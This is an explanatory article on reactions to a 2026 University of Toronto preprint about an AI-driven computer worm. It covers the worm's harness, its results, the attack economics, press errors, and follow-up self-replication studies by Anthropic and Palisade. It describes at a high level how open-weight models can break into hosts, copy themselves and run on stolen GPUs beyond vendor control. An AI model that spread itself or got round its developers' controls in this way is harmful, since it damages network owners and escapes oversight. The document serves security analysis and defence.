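# Reactions to the cheap autonomous AI worm of June 2026

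## The Toronto experiment and its press coverage

On 2 June 2026 a team under Nicolas Papernot, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Toronto, published a preprint, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. It describes a program that spread by itself through a laboratory network, using a free AI model to work out how to break into each machine it reached. The prototype, here called the Toronto worm, never left the laboratory. News of it got out the same evening. Over the following months, security researchers, companies and governments argued about how cheap such an attack would be, who could build one and what might stop it.

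### Worms and the flaws they use

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone clicking on anything. According to Gizmodo's *‘A Fundamentally New Threat’*, a classic virus spreads only when someone is tricked into opening an infected file.

WannaCry is the usual modern example of a worm. In 2017 it infected more than 300,000 machines in 150 countries, locked their data and demanded payment in bitcoin, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report that broke the Toronto story. Every copy used the same attack on the same flaw in Windows, so a machine with the fix installed was safe. The fix had existed for months when WannaCry struck, as the trade site The Hacker News pointed out, but the worm spread among machines whose owners had not installed it.

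A known vulnerability is a flaw that somebody has publicly disclosed, whether or not a given machine has the fix. A zero-day is a flaw that defenders don't yet know about, so no fix exists. A misconfiguration is a weakness in a system's setup rather than its code, such as a reused password, so a software update won't remove it. WannaCry needed only one known vulnerability, while the Toronto worm exploited a wide range of known vulnerabilities and misconfigurations.

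Most news reports said that older worms exploited one flaw each, which is slightly oversimplified. Stuxnet, which the New York Times listed among such worms, exploited several. Papernot was more accurate in an October interview with the news agency AFP, published by eNCA as *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), when he said that a worm used to exploit "a fixed set of vulnerabilities". Its programmer chose the attacks beforehand, and defenders stopped the spread by fixing those vulnerabilities.

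### What the Toronto team built

The Toronto worm used an AI model to choose its attacks instead of relying on a fixed set. The model examined each host (any machine on the network, from a server to a camera), identified likely weaknesses and picked an attack to match.

The model was open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Most frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, run on their developers' servers, where the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Nobody has that control over a downloaded model. U of T Engineering's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* explained that a user with enough technical knowledge can remove such a model's safety training. The team withheld the model's name but disclosed that it came out in 2025 and fits on a single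 high-end graphics processor, or GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI.

A model only produces text, so to act on a network it needs a harness, which is software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. The Toronto harness took the model through the job one stage at a time: look around the network, get into a host, gain full control of it, and install a copy. Within each stage, the model made a plan, compared it with what had already failed, ran a command and summarised the outcome. When an approach kept failing, the harness made the model try another. Copies of the worm also passed along the passwords they found, so passwords from one host could open another.

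The other novelty was that the team designed the worm to run its model on GPUs in the machines it had compromised. Printers and cameras are far too weak to run the model, so a copy on such a device sent its prompts to a more powerful compromised machine and acted on the output. Because the victims' machines supply the computing power, each further infection would cost the attacker almost nothing, a claim that appeared in many of the headlines.

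Self-spreading attacks involving AI models existed before June. The Hacker News listed two: Morris II, a malicious prompt that passed itself between AI email assistants, and ClawWorm, which spread through groups of AI agents in March 2026. Both targeted AI applications, whereas in the Toronto experiment an AI model attacked ordinary computers.

### The runs and their results

For the test, the researchers built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, cut off from the internet. Twenty-five were Linux servers or workstations, four ran Windows Server, and four simulated internet-of-things (IoT) devices (a printer, a camera, a smart-home hub and an industrial sensor). Press coverage nevertheless dwelt on the laptops, printers and cameras. The researchers had planted at least one weakness on every host and installed no active defences, a choice that critics later made central to their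 case.

Each of the 15 runs began with one copy of the worm on one machine, with no map of the network, and lasted seven days without human help. The team had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous copies of the network, so the worm's model ran on a shared pool of processors that stood in for captured ones. The runs therefore provided evidence that the worm could spread adaptively, but not that it could run on stolen processors. The researchers tested the capture of a GPU machine separately, and The Hacker News reported that the worm got its own model running and launched a copy in 68.8% of those attempts.

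On average, a run ended as follows.

| Stage reached | Hosts | Share of all 33 hosts | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness correctly identified | 31.3 | 94.8% | – |
| Host compromised (full control) | 23.1 | 70.0% | 73.8% |
| Copy of the worm running | 20.4 | 61.8% | 88.3% |

The preprint gives 73.8% as the share of the network that the worm compromised, but 23.1 of 33 hosts is 70.0%. The higher figure comes from dividing by 31.3, the number of hosts whose weakness the worm had correctly identified. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, repeated the error in Fortune, reporting that the worm broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines on the network. The Hacker News was more accurate, referring to three-quarters of the hosts that the worm "actively targeted". The difference is about one host per run and changes nothing important. The 62% that most outlets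 quoted for the spread of copies is correct as a share of the whole network.

Only 44% of individual attempts to take over a host succeeded, but the worm eventually took over 70% of the hosts because new copies could retry machines that other copies had failed to break into. Success rates varied widely between hosts, from 15 of 15 attempts on the easiest to one of 54 on the hardest. In most failed attempts, the model chose a sensible attack but made mistakes in the code. The 44% measures how good the model was at breaking in, while the 70% also reflects a week of uninterrupted retrying on a network that nobody was monitoring.

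The worm took about five days to reach half the network because the model had to answer hundreds of queries for every target. WannaCry needed no such queries because it replayed one ready-made attack.

### From "unstoppable" to a dispute among experts

The industry was already nervous when the story appeared. In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 40 organisations that maintain critical infrastructure so that they could repair their systems first. OpenAI restricted a similar model within weeks, and on 2 June itself Anthropic promised access to 150 more organisations.

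In a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, the reporter noted that Anthropic and OpenAI could at least decide who used their models, whereas nobody can restrict a model that is already free to download. The article opened by describing a worm "capable of targeting any known flaw in the world's computers" and of quickly spreading mayhem across the internet. Papernot told the paper that only "a perfectly secure system" would be safe from it. Dan Lahav, who heads Irregular, a firm that works on AI security risks, was more sceptical. He said that laboratory results are usually well ahead of what attackers can do in practice, and that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" in ways that can set off alarms.

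The next wave of coverage left out Lahav's doubts. Early in the afternoon of 3 June, Eastern time, Gizmodo published a story with a headline about a worm that "Might Be Unstoppable". It quoted only the researchers, though further down it reported the five days and the reason for them.

Fortune's article, for which Goldman had interviewed outsiders, appeared less than an hour later. Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a nonprofit for AI security, called the result "bigger than Mythos" because a generic model had proved good enough to direct a worm. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing firm Dvuln, called the research "an important warning sign rather than a surprise". O'Reilly accepted that AI-driven spread was a real and growing capability, but the targets in Toronto were vulnerable by design, and real companies have monitoring and access barriers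 that could change the outcome a great deal.

McGraw and Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* both used the phrase "wake-up call" that day, the latter quoting David Lie, a computer scientist who wanted countermeasures as soon as possible. Lie was the only person quoted in the article who had not worked on the worm, but he is Papernot's colleague at Toronto and had reviewed the paper, so his view is less independent than McGraw's or O'Reilly's.

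By 25 June, the press was covering the disagreement among experts. Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* took its title from Tom Vazdar, a professor at the Open Institute of Technology and the most alarmed of the three experts it quoted, but the line below the title said that not everyone saw cause for panic. Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University called the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment" and expected even basic monitoring to detect some of its activity. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University said the claim that the worm could target almost any device, which is close to the title of the university's own announcement, was "technically correct and emotionally misleading", because any connected machine with vulnerable software has been open to attack for decades. He still approved of the research and thought academics should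 do such work before criminals do.

Cheek (2026) wrote in a July opinion piece for the technology site TechRadar, *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, that the worm "isn't a breakthrough. It's a confirmation."

The tone changed without a new experiment or a new preprint. Lahav and O'Reilly had made the main objection within a day of the preprint's release. Later reporters had more time and asked more people, and the objection went from a few paragraphs on 2 June to half an article by the end of the month.

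Anthropic brought the worm back into the news in October by warning that small AI models might be "months away" from copying themselves onto household gadgets. In *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) asked Papernot what was new, and he said that one model can be split across several cheap devices, such as TV boxes, which run it together. The Toronto worm had needed at least one powerful machine within reach. Papernot also told AFP that month, in an interview carried by eNCA, that a human still has to launch the malware, a point that had been lost in talk of its autonomy.

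### What the reports got wrong

The most consequential error concerns zero-days. The Toronto prototype "does not root out unknown weaknesses", as U of T Engineering put it, and the team drew the planted weaknesses from public catalogues of flaws and common mistakes. But Goldman, moving from Mythos to the Toronto worm, wrote that such attackers could now get in without "already-known exploits", and a reader would naturally conclude that the worm discovers new flaws as Mythos does. Goldman's phrase is partly accurate, because on some hosts the weakness was a familiar type of mistake with no published exploit to copy, so the worm had to locate the exact spot and write its own attack code. That takes some skill, but much less than finding unknown flaws in widely used software.

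The test network had no internet connection, although Fortune also described the worm as reading new security advisories online in real time. The researchers put three recently disclosed vulnerabilities, all newer than the model's training data, on the test hosts and supplied the published information about them in a local library. A worm outside the test network might well fetch advisories itself, and U of T Engineering presented this as a possibility, but nobody has seen this worm do it.

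The New York Times's word "quickly" is hard to reconcile with the five days the worm took to spread through half of a small, undefended network. "Any known flaw" also goes too far, because one host held out 53 times out of 54. Scientific American said the worm learned as it spread, which is true only in a loose sense. The model's parameters never changed. The worm kept notes and shared passwords, so later copies started with more information than earlier ones, but they were no better at using it.

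WannaCry spread widely because many people had not installed a patch that was already months old. Gizmodo wrongly told its readers that a prompt patch had ended the worm. The error matters for the comparison with Toronto, because many of the weaknesses on the test network also had fixes that nobody had applied.

Live Science made several smaller mistakes. It called CleverHans a cybersecurity firm, but CleverHans is Papernot's academic laboratory at the university and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. It defined an open-weight model as one whose training data is public, but developers often release a model's parameters without the training data, and an attacker needs only the parameters. It said the model ran on "normal computers", though it needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, the kind found in data centres and expensive workstations. It also left uncorrected Vazdar's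 remark that a captured camera becomes "a thinking node". In this design, the camera only sends queries to a machine with a GPU, which runs the model.

InternetUA's *Нова тактика кібератак* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the New York Times report, wrongly states that the researchers modified the open model to make it better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They ran the model without modifying it and built the harness, which they credit for the result.

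## Why the worm was called cheap

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues wrote that, because the worm runs on stolen computing power, "the attacker's marginal cost per new infection is zero". Marginal cost is what the attacker pays to compromise one more machine, not counting anything spent before the first. Papernot kept that distinction in the University of Toronto's announcement, saying that the cost would drop to nearly zero "once a worm is launched". Some news coverage did not. eWeek's *Researchers Build ‘AI Worm’ That Chooses Its Own Attack Path* (2026) applied his "nearly zero" to the cost of launching a worm, and Gizmodo wrote that the worm could take over a network "at almost no cost".

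### Fixed cost and marginal cost

The total cost of an attack is F + c × n, where F is the cost of developing and launching it, c is the cost of infecting each further machine, and n is the number of machines infected. The cost per machine is therefore F/n + c. If c is zero, this is just F/n, which falls as the worm spreads.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a worm costs $100,000 to develop and launch and nothing per machine after that. An expert who breaks into machines by hand needs $10,000 of preparation but charges $2,000 per machine.

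| Invented example | Cost per machine at 20 machines | Cost per machine at 20,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (F = $100,000, c = $0) | $5,000 | $5 |
| Expert (F = $10,000, c = $2,000) | $2,500 | $2,000.50 |

The expert is cheaper than the worm for attacks on fewer than 45 machines. From 45 machines on, the worm is cheaper, and at 20,000 it costs one four-hundredth as much per machine. A marginal cost of zero therefore makes an attack cheap only if the worm spreads widely. In an average Toronto run, the worm copied itself to about 20 hosts, so the experiment produced no evidence that it can spread on the scale shown in the right-hand column.

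### What was new about the cost

Guan and colleagues do not present a low c as new. They write that ordinary worms already spread "at near-zero marginal cost to the attacker". Like the AI worm, WannaCry ran on its victims' machines, but its ready-made attack needed very little computing power.

Ordinary worms could not adjust to their targets, though, and tailoring an attack took paid experts. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they hit, from attacks that need effort for each victim. An attacker who spends effort on each victim reaches far fewer people, and so has to pick victims worth much more than average. Such victims are rare, since by Herley's figure fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Most people therefore never face a tailored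 attack, even if they neglect basic precautions.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defined the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing the attack. A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals concentrated on popular software. They also treated all their victims alike, because studying each one would have taken too much labour. Carlini and colleagues predicted that language models would let attackers study each victim while still attacking many. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) repeated the prediction for AI agents four months before the Toronto preprint.

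The Toronto team claims that its worm combines the two, which lowers c in the formula twice. The AI model replaces the expert, so c drops from the expert's fee to the price of running the model. Running the model on victims' machines then removes that price too. Replacing the expert saves far more than stealing the computing power does.

### How much the stolen computing saves

The experiment had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous week-long runs, which is two GPUs, or 336 GPU-hours, per run. The worm compromised an average of 23.1 hosts per run, so each host took about 14.5 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, an attacker who paid for all of that time would spend roughly $29 per host.

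If c is $29 instead of zero, the invented worm's cost per machine at 20,000 machines rises from $5 to $34, and the attacker's total bill rises from $100,000 to $680,000. But $34 is still less than 2% of what the expert costs.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also point to low prices. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length attempt on a simulated company network of about 20 hosts cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. Those prices are per attempt, not per successful attack, and GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through. As models improve, the price per successful attack gets closer to the price per attempt. In AISI's December 2026 report on its Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model running with its safeguards off, took over a better-secured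 network in every completed run.

Cost aside, an attacker might still prefer stolen GPUs to rented ones, because a rental company can close an account and tell investigators who opened it. When a worm runs on its victims' hardware, "there is no API key to revoke," as The Hacker News put it.

### The victim's bill and the defender's

Several commentators stressed that the worm's victims pay to run it. Tom Vazdar told Live Science that the attacker's marginal cost "drops to essentially zero". The research and advisory firm Forrester wrote in *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* that the victim's infrastructure becomes part of the attacker's "operating budget", while security teams already worry about what their own AI tools cost to run. Forrester called this asymmetry "brutal" and advised companies to judge their defensive AI agents by failure rates and quality of work as well as cost.

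Defenders do pay more than attackers, but the sums may be modest. Based on the Toronto figures, a company that used a similar AI system to search its own machines for weaknesses might spend around $30 per machine on computing. It would also start with the network map and passwords, which the worm had to find for itself. The larger expense is probably the staff who fix the weaknesses, and Gary McGraw told Goldman he wanted companies to spend more on that work. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* described the marginal cost as zero for the attacker and "considerable for victims". It gave no figure, but the description is plausible if the victims' cost includes the clean-up.

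Forrester also mistakenly wrote that the worm took 2,520 hours "on average" to complete all the runs. That number is the sum of 15 runs of 168 hours each. The runs took place side by side, so all 15 were finished in a week. A reader who took 2,520 hours for the length of one attack would think the worm needed 15 weeks.

### Costs that "zero" leaves out

Guan and colleagues limit the claim to what happens after "initial deployment". Before that, someone with considerable skill has to build the worm, and someone has to provide the first GPU. In the scenario they tested, the worm entered the company network with its model already running on captured machines elsewhere. An attacker starting from nothing would have to buy, rent or steal a GPU. The preprint cites prices of $25,000 to $40,000 for recent data-centre GPUs.

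After launch, c stays at zero only while the worm can find computing power to steal. The researchers designated five of the 33 hosts as GPU machines, a generous share for an office network. In the main runs, the laboratory's shared pool stood in for these machines and gave each run about as much capacity as a worm would have after capturing a few of them. The researchers acknowledge that a worm starting with a single GPU might spread more slowly.

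The researchers' separate test of GPU capture was also easier than a real attack, because they gave the worm each machine's administrator password. It still succeeded in only 22 of 32 attempts, while ordinary copies, which use a model running elsewhere, succeeded in 30 of 32 on the same machines. The researchers attribute the gap mostly to how fiddly it is to install the model, and expect a better harness to close much of it.

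Nobody knows how many networks contain a suitable GPU. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with enough memory for the worm's model. They base this on about $472 billion of revenue and the prices above, though dividing revenue by price gives 12 to 19 million. Sales totals also don't show how the chips are spread across networks, since a cloud company may have many thousands in one building.

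Guan and colleagues write on their project website that they expect the supply to grow as more consumer devices become able to run language models. Forrester warned that attackers could misuse the "AI PC" on an employee's desk. Few of those machines have the 80 gigabytes of graphics memory that the Toronto model needs. The rest would suit a worm that uses a smaller model or splits its model across several devices, as Papernot suggested in October. The June experiment tested neither. Without a GPU inside the network, the worm depends on one elsewhere, and if the attacker has to supply it, c is no longer zero. The Hacker News therefore advised companies to isolate their GPU machines from the rest of the network.

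The time the worm takes to spread is also a drawback for the attacker, even when it costs no money. Each GPU in the test could handle only three to six queries at once, so the worm's copies have to queue unless it keeps capturing GPUs. The worm took five days to reach half the test network, and on any of those days the owner of a real network might have installed a fix or noticed something odd.

Victims also had plenty of chances to notice the worm. More than half of its attempts to take over a host failed, and Forrester pointed out that modern security tools could detect such failures. Jamieson O'Reilly told Goldman that a worm carrying its own AI model has to move very large files around the network, which creates unusual traffic. He expected this advantage for defenders to fade as models shrink. Detection can raise the cost per machine without adding to the attacker's total bill, because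 if it stops the spread, F is divided among fewer machines. The invented worm costs $5 per machine if it reaches 20,000 machines and $5,000 if an alarm stops it at 20. The cost per machine therefore depends much more on the defences the worm meets than on whether c is zero or $29.

Finally, taking over a machine earns nothing by itself. The Toronto worm only took control of machines and copied itself. A criminal would also have to collect a ransom or sell stolen data, which can take work for every victim. In *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, Herley argued that many technically possible attacks never happen because criminals don't expect to profit from them. For a criminal, c also includes the cost of turning access into money.

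### Would low-value machines become targets?

Guan and colleagues predict that attackers will have a reason to target every machine on the internet, because even one without valuable data can serve as "a launching pad" for the next attack. Cheek, who works for the security company Flare, applied the idea to mid-sized organisations. He wrote that attackers had largely ignored them because they were not worth the engineering effort, but that once tailored attacks cost almost nothing, "being uninteresting stops protecting you". A security company benefits if customers believe this, but the reasoning is the same as Herley's, with a lower cost per attack.

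*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) states that an attack is profitable when its chance of success is greater than its cost divided by the value of the target. With an even chance of success, a $2,000 attack is profitable only if the target is worth more than $4,000, while a $30 attack is profitable against anything worth more than $60. If attacks cost nothing, every target is worth attacking, which is why the prediction covers every machine. But the risk of setting off an alarm can still deter an attacker, who may not want to risk losing a valuable server they already control to gain a printer.

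The Toronto experiment supports part of the prediction. The worm could attack connected devices as well as servers, and passwords from one host gave it access to others, so a machine with nothing worth stealing could still be useful. The experiment doesn't show what criminals would choose to attack, because the researchers gave the worm the goal of compromising as many hosts as possible.

Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron for secrets that a criminal could use. A model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional scanning tool, with fewer false alarms. The search cost $60 to $100 with the model and $1.50 with the tool. They estimated that the model was worth using only if a password would earn the criminal more than 40 cents. In 2025 they conceded that some of their attacks were still too expensive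 to use widely, but they expected prices to keep falling.

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that used a language model to run an extortion attack from start to finish for about $0.70. Average ransoms had passed $2 million because gangs favoured large victims, and the paper predicts that automation will make smaller victims profitable. It also claims that open-weight models can bring the cost down to zero, but that figure excludes hardware and electricity. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the shortage of human attackers matters most when many targets open up at once, such as after a large password leak. AI agents could work through all of those targets, which a gang can't do by hand.

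Criminals have long hijacked cameras and other cheap devices in bulk and used them to flood websites with traffic. The prediction is that the owners of such devices, and small companies, will start to face tailored attacks as well as mass-produced ones. So far the evidence for this consists of prototypes and calculations rather than records of whom criminals have attacked. Trevor Horwitz, head of security at the vendor TrustNet, told TechTarget that attackers would more likely begin by using AI for parts of an attack, such as scouting a network or writing phishing messages. That would also make tailored attacks cheaper, so small companies could become worth attacking before anyone releases an AI worm.

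## What an attacker would need to build one

Building such a worm takes an AI model, hardware to run it on, and people who can write the harness. The Toronto team's model was free and ran on a single GPU. People who disagree over who could build a worm therefore mostly disagree about how much skill it takes and how much of that skill a better model can replace.

### A model that nobody can switch off

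Account bans and rate limits (caps on how many requests each user can send) work because every request to a vendor's model passes through the vendor's computers. The developer of a downloaded model never sees the requests, so it can't apply either measure. A downloaded model can still refuse requests because it learned to do so in training, but Guan and colleagues point out that an attacker who fully controls the machine can get round these refusals. The Toronto team did not retrain its model, so any safety training the model had was still in place and did not prevent the attacks.

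Guan and colleagues conclude that vendors' controls, even perfect ones, would be "structurally irrelevant" to halting the worm. To test this cleanly, they kept the worm from using any API keys it found. An API key is a password that lets a program use a paid online service such as a frontier model. A future worm could also steal and use these keys, but if the vendor cancelled them, the worm would still have its own model.

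The argument holds for a worm that is already running. But an attacker has to build it first, and may well want programming help from a frontier model, which the vendor can refuse. Attackers also keep using vendors' models even though free ones exist. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers used the company's Claude models. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which Claude carried out 80–90% of the operations. Those attackers took the risk that Anthropic would notice them, presumably because its models were better than any they could download.

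### Why earlier tests made small models look harmless

Before June, the policy debate was mostly about the largest models. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat Mythos and the pace of AI progress in hacking as a national security risk. CleverHans Lab, Papernot's research group, said people had "dismissed" smaller open-weight models as too weak to be a significant threat.

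They had some evidence for this. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that tests whether an AI agent could obtain resources, steal a model's parameters, install a copy elsewhere and keep it running. They tested five frontier models and found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models managed many of the components and were improving rapidly. Smaller, less capable models therefore seemed safe. Guan and colleagues also cite a 2025 assessment that put all 17 models tested in its lowest risk category for hacking, because none completed an attack from start to finish against state-of-the-art defences.

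Guan and colleagues think many earlier tests underrated the models by using too simple a harness. They distinguish a model's stored knowledge from its ability to reason. A small model stores fewer facts, so it may correctly identify what kind of flaw a server has but fail because it lacks the exact details needed to write the attack. A harness can look up those details and supply them when needed. It can also record what has already failed, which small models tend to lose track of.

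The worm's failures fit this explanation. In 66% of the cases where it could not take over a host, the model identified the weakness and picked a suitable technique but failed because it wrote faulty attack code. In another 25%, it identified the type of flaw but couldn't find the exact spot.

Guan and colleagues offer the explanation as a hypothesis, and differences between the tests could account for part of the gap. The 17 models faced strong defences and the Toronto worm faced none, so the same small model might fail the first test and pass the second. Guan and colleagues cite Incalmo, a harness for attacking whole networks, which provides better support. After its designers reorganised it around the usual stages of an attack, it succeeded in 37 of 40 test environments. But Incalmo relied on large closed models, so its results are better evidence of the value of a good harness than of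 what small models can do.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that about 37% of the worm's full attacks succeeded. He considered this rate high enough to be concerning but low enough to make the experiment a useful test for future open-weight models. Running a newer model in the same harness could show how many of the failures were due to the model.

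### "Bigger than Mythos"

Gary McGraw called the Toronto result "bigger than Mythos" because, unlike Mythos, a generic open-weight model is available to anyone who wants to misuse it. He told Goldman that such a model "just sort of grinds relentlessly, looking for bugs".

Mythos was far more capable than the Toronto worm, because it could find zero-days and the worm could not. McGraw blurred this difference by saying the worm could try "any bug that it can find". Guan and colleagues reply that most real attacks don't need zero-days, because so many systems are unpatched or badly set up. McGraw's comparison is therefore reasonable as a judgement about how many people could misuse each model. But an attacker with Mythos would be much more dangerous against a well-maintained target.

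Bob Hutchins made a more modest claim in June, telling Live Science that the experiment undercuts the assumption that only the most advanced models are dangerous. One harmful small model is enough to show this, without comparing it to Mythos. Forrester likewise said the research had moved the conversation "somewhere more uncomfortable" by extending it to small open-weight models.

### From one GPU to fifteen TV boxes

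An attacker could rent a suitable GPU for a week for $336, at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Almost anyone with the skill to build the worm could afford that.

In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at Anthropic, looked at whether a self-spreading AI would need even one powerful machine. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reports several experiments, each covering part of the process.

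| Experiment | Result | What it did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Run a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 real Android TV boxes | The model worked, very slowly | Breaking in or spreading |
| Have a model with 9 billion parameters get an AI model running on nine types of hardware | Success on eight of the nine | Breaking in or spreading |
| Release a worm among eight cloud computers imitating Android devices | GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials | Getting past a password, or spreading on real devices |

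The 15 TV boxes cost about $55 each, or $825 in total. None had enough memory for the whole model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, so each box ran a piece of it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), a software engineer's blog post, gives the model's speed as 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 1,400 an hour. If attacking one target took 300 answers of 200 tokens each, which are invented but plausible figures, the model would need about 43 hours to write them.

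Anthropic similarly estimated that each new copy would probably take a day or more (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*).

No experiment put all the steps together. The real TV boxes never infected one another, and the simulated devices that did had no password on the connection the worm used. Zhou and Freeman therefore called those results an upper bound and wrote, in a passage Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the test, and it is much larger than the model on the TV boxes. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

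The forecast that small models may be "months away" from copying themselves between household devices is based on how quickly they have improved. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at that pace, with small self-copying models possible "soon after". A model that matched GLM-5.2 could complete the simplified test, but a worm on real devices would also have to break into them and do all its reasoning with a model small enough to run there.

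Small models might become capable enough for a worm through a better harness as well as better training. Nolan reported that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Like the Toronto harness, the notes gave the models information they would otherwise have lacked.

If such a worm got loose, Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. At one doubling every three days, a single device would become two million in about nine weeks if nobody interfered. That is roughly the size of Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly cheap Android TV boxes, that criminals built with ordinary malware. Stanciuc reported that Kimwolf's devices together have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end Nvidia H100 GPUs, or one GPU for every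 50,000 devices. An attacker who mainly wants computing power would do better to rent it, but the TV boxes have the advantage that no company can shut them all off at once.

### Reactions to Anthropic's warning

Papernot was not surprised by the warning. He told Vennavally-Rao that smart-home devices are usually poorly secured because people used to consider them low-value targets. He said AI gives attackers reasons to want them, either to reach more sensitive machines or to gain extra computing power for attacking places such as hospitals.

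Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, was much more critical. In a post on X that Nolan quoted, Kurtzer complained that Anthropic had "engineered" its experiment to succeed and had still not shown what its headline promised. He noted that Anthropic's own software had launched the AI programs, that the researchers had explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the objection that the model controlling the worm did not run on the devices.

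The instruction to spread matters if the worry is an AI that copies itself against its makers' wishes, but it matters much less for a criminal's worm, because the criminal would give that instruction. The missing login is a more serious problem, since breaking in was the step at which the Toronto worm failed most often. However, Kimwolf's operators broke into some two million cheap TV boxes without needing AI. The location of the controlling model is the strongest objection, because the warning is about models that need no large computer anywhere.

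Saxton ran a simpler test at home. He put a model with one billion parameters on a small computer with 4 GB of memory, the same amount as each of Anthropic's TV boxes, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices to control. It followed the rules but tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. One evening with one very small model proves little, but it shows why Anthropic had to spread a larger model over 15 boxes.

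Bonifacic (2026) judged the threat "less novel than it seems" in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. Kimwolf supports that view on taking over devices, but AI would add the ability to work out how to run on a device the worm's author had never seen. Anthropic's forecast also needs close examination because the company sells access to closed models and so has a commercial interest in warnings about free ones, though it was open about the limits of its tests.

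### How much skill it takes

According to the University of Toronto's announcement, building an AI worm "still demands technical expertise", but "highly skilled hackers" no longer need cutting-edge AI or much money. Jamieson O'Reilly told Goldman that AI is "steadily reducing the expertise required to build autonomous offensive capabilities". Both can be right, because the university was describing the skill needed in June 2026 and O'Reilly was describing a trend.

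The Toronto project needed a good deal of skill. Six researchers worked on it, and different members built the worm's memory, its tools, its system for sharing information between copies, and the laboratory that contained it. Much of their expertise went into the harness. For instance, the model kept making errors when installing a copy on a new machine, so the team wrote tools that did most of the installation and left the model to fix whatever went wrong. With those tools, 88% of installations succeeded. The researchers left such details out of the preprint, so an attacker who read it would still have to solve many of the same problems.

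But someone only has to solve these problems once. A finished harness is software that its author can sell and others can steal or leak. Criminals already buy malware and access to hacked machines from specialists, so many more people may be able to use an AI worm than to build one.

A better model could also do some of the work that the Toronto team did by hand. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a harness that makes up for a weak model, so a stronger model should need less help. Guan and colleagues expect faulty attack code, their worm's main problem, to become rarer as models improve. Anthropic's report on misuse gives O'Reilly's claim some support from real attacks, finding that AI lets attackers work faster and more widely "with fewer resources". However, the report measures the speed, scale and depth of attacks. AI could increase all three for an expert, so these measures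 don't show whether people with less skill are now succeeding.

### Palisade's self-replication study

On 7 May, almost four weeks before the Toronto preprint, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published a more direct test of stronger models. It tested whether AI agents could hack a machine, install a working AI model on it, and have that model attack the next machine. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported that the researchers gave the agents ordinary Linux tools and deliberately vulnerable systems to attack. The agents had to break in through a flawed web application, copy over the model's parameters and harness, start the model, and check that it answered a query.

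In Palisade's tests, the success rate rose within a year from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Palisade also tested Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, which succeeded in 33% of attempts. The year's gains suggest that better models can achieve some of what the Toronto team achieved with its harness. The two experiments are hard to compare directly because Palisade told its agents where the targets were, while the Toronto worm had to explore a network of 33 varied hosts.

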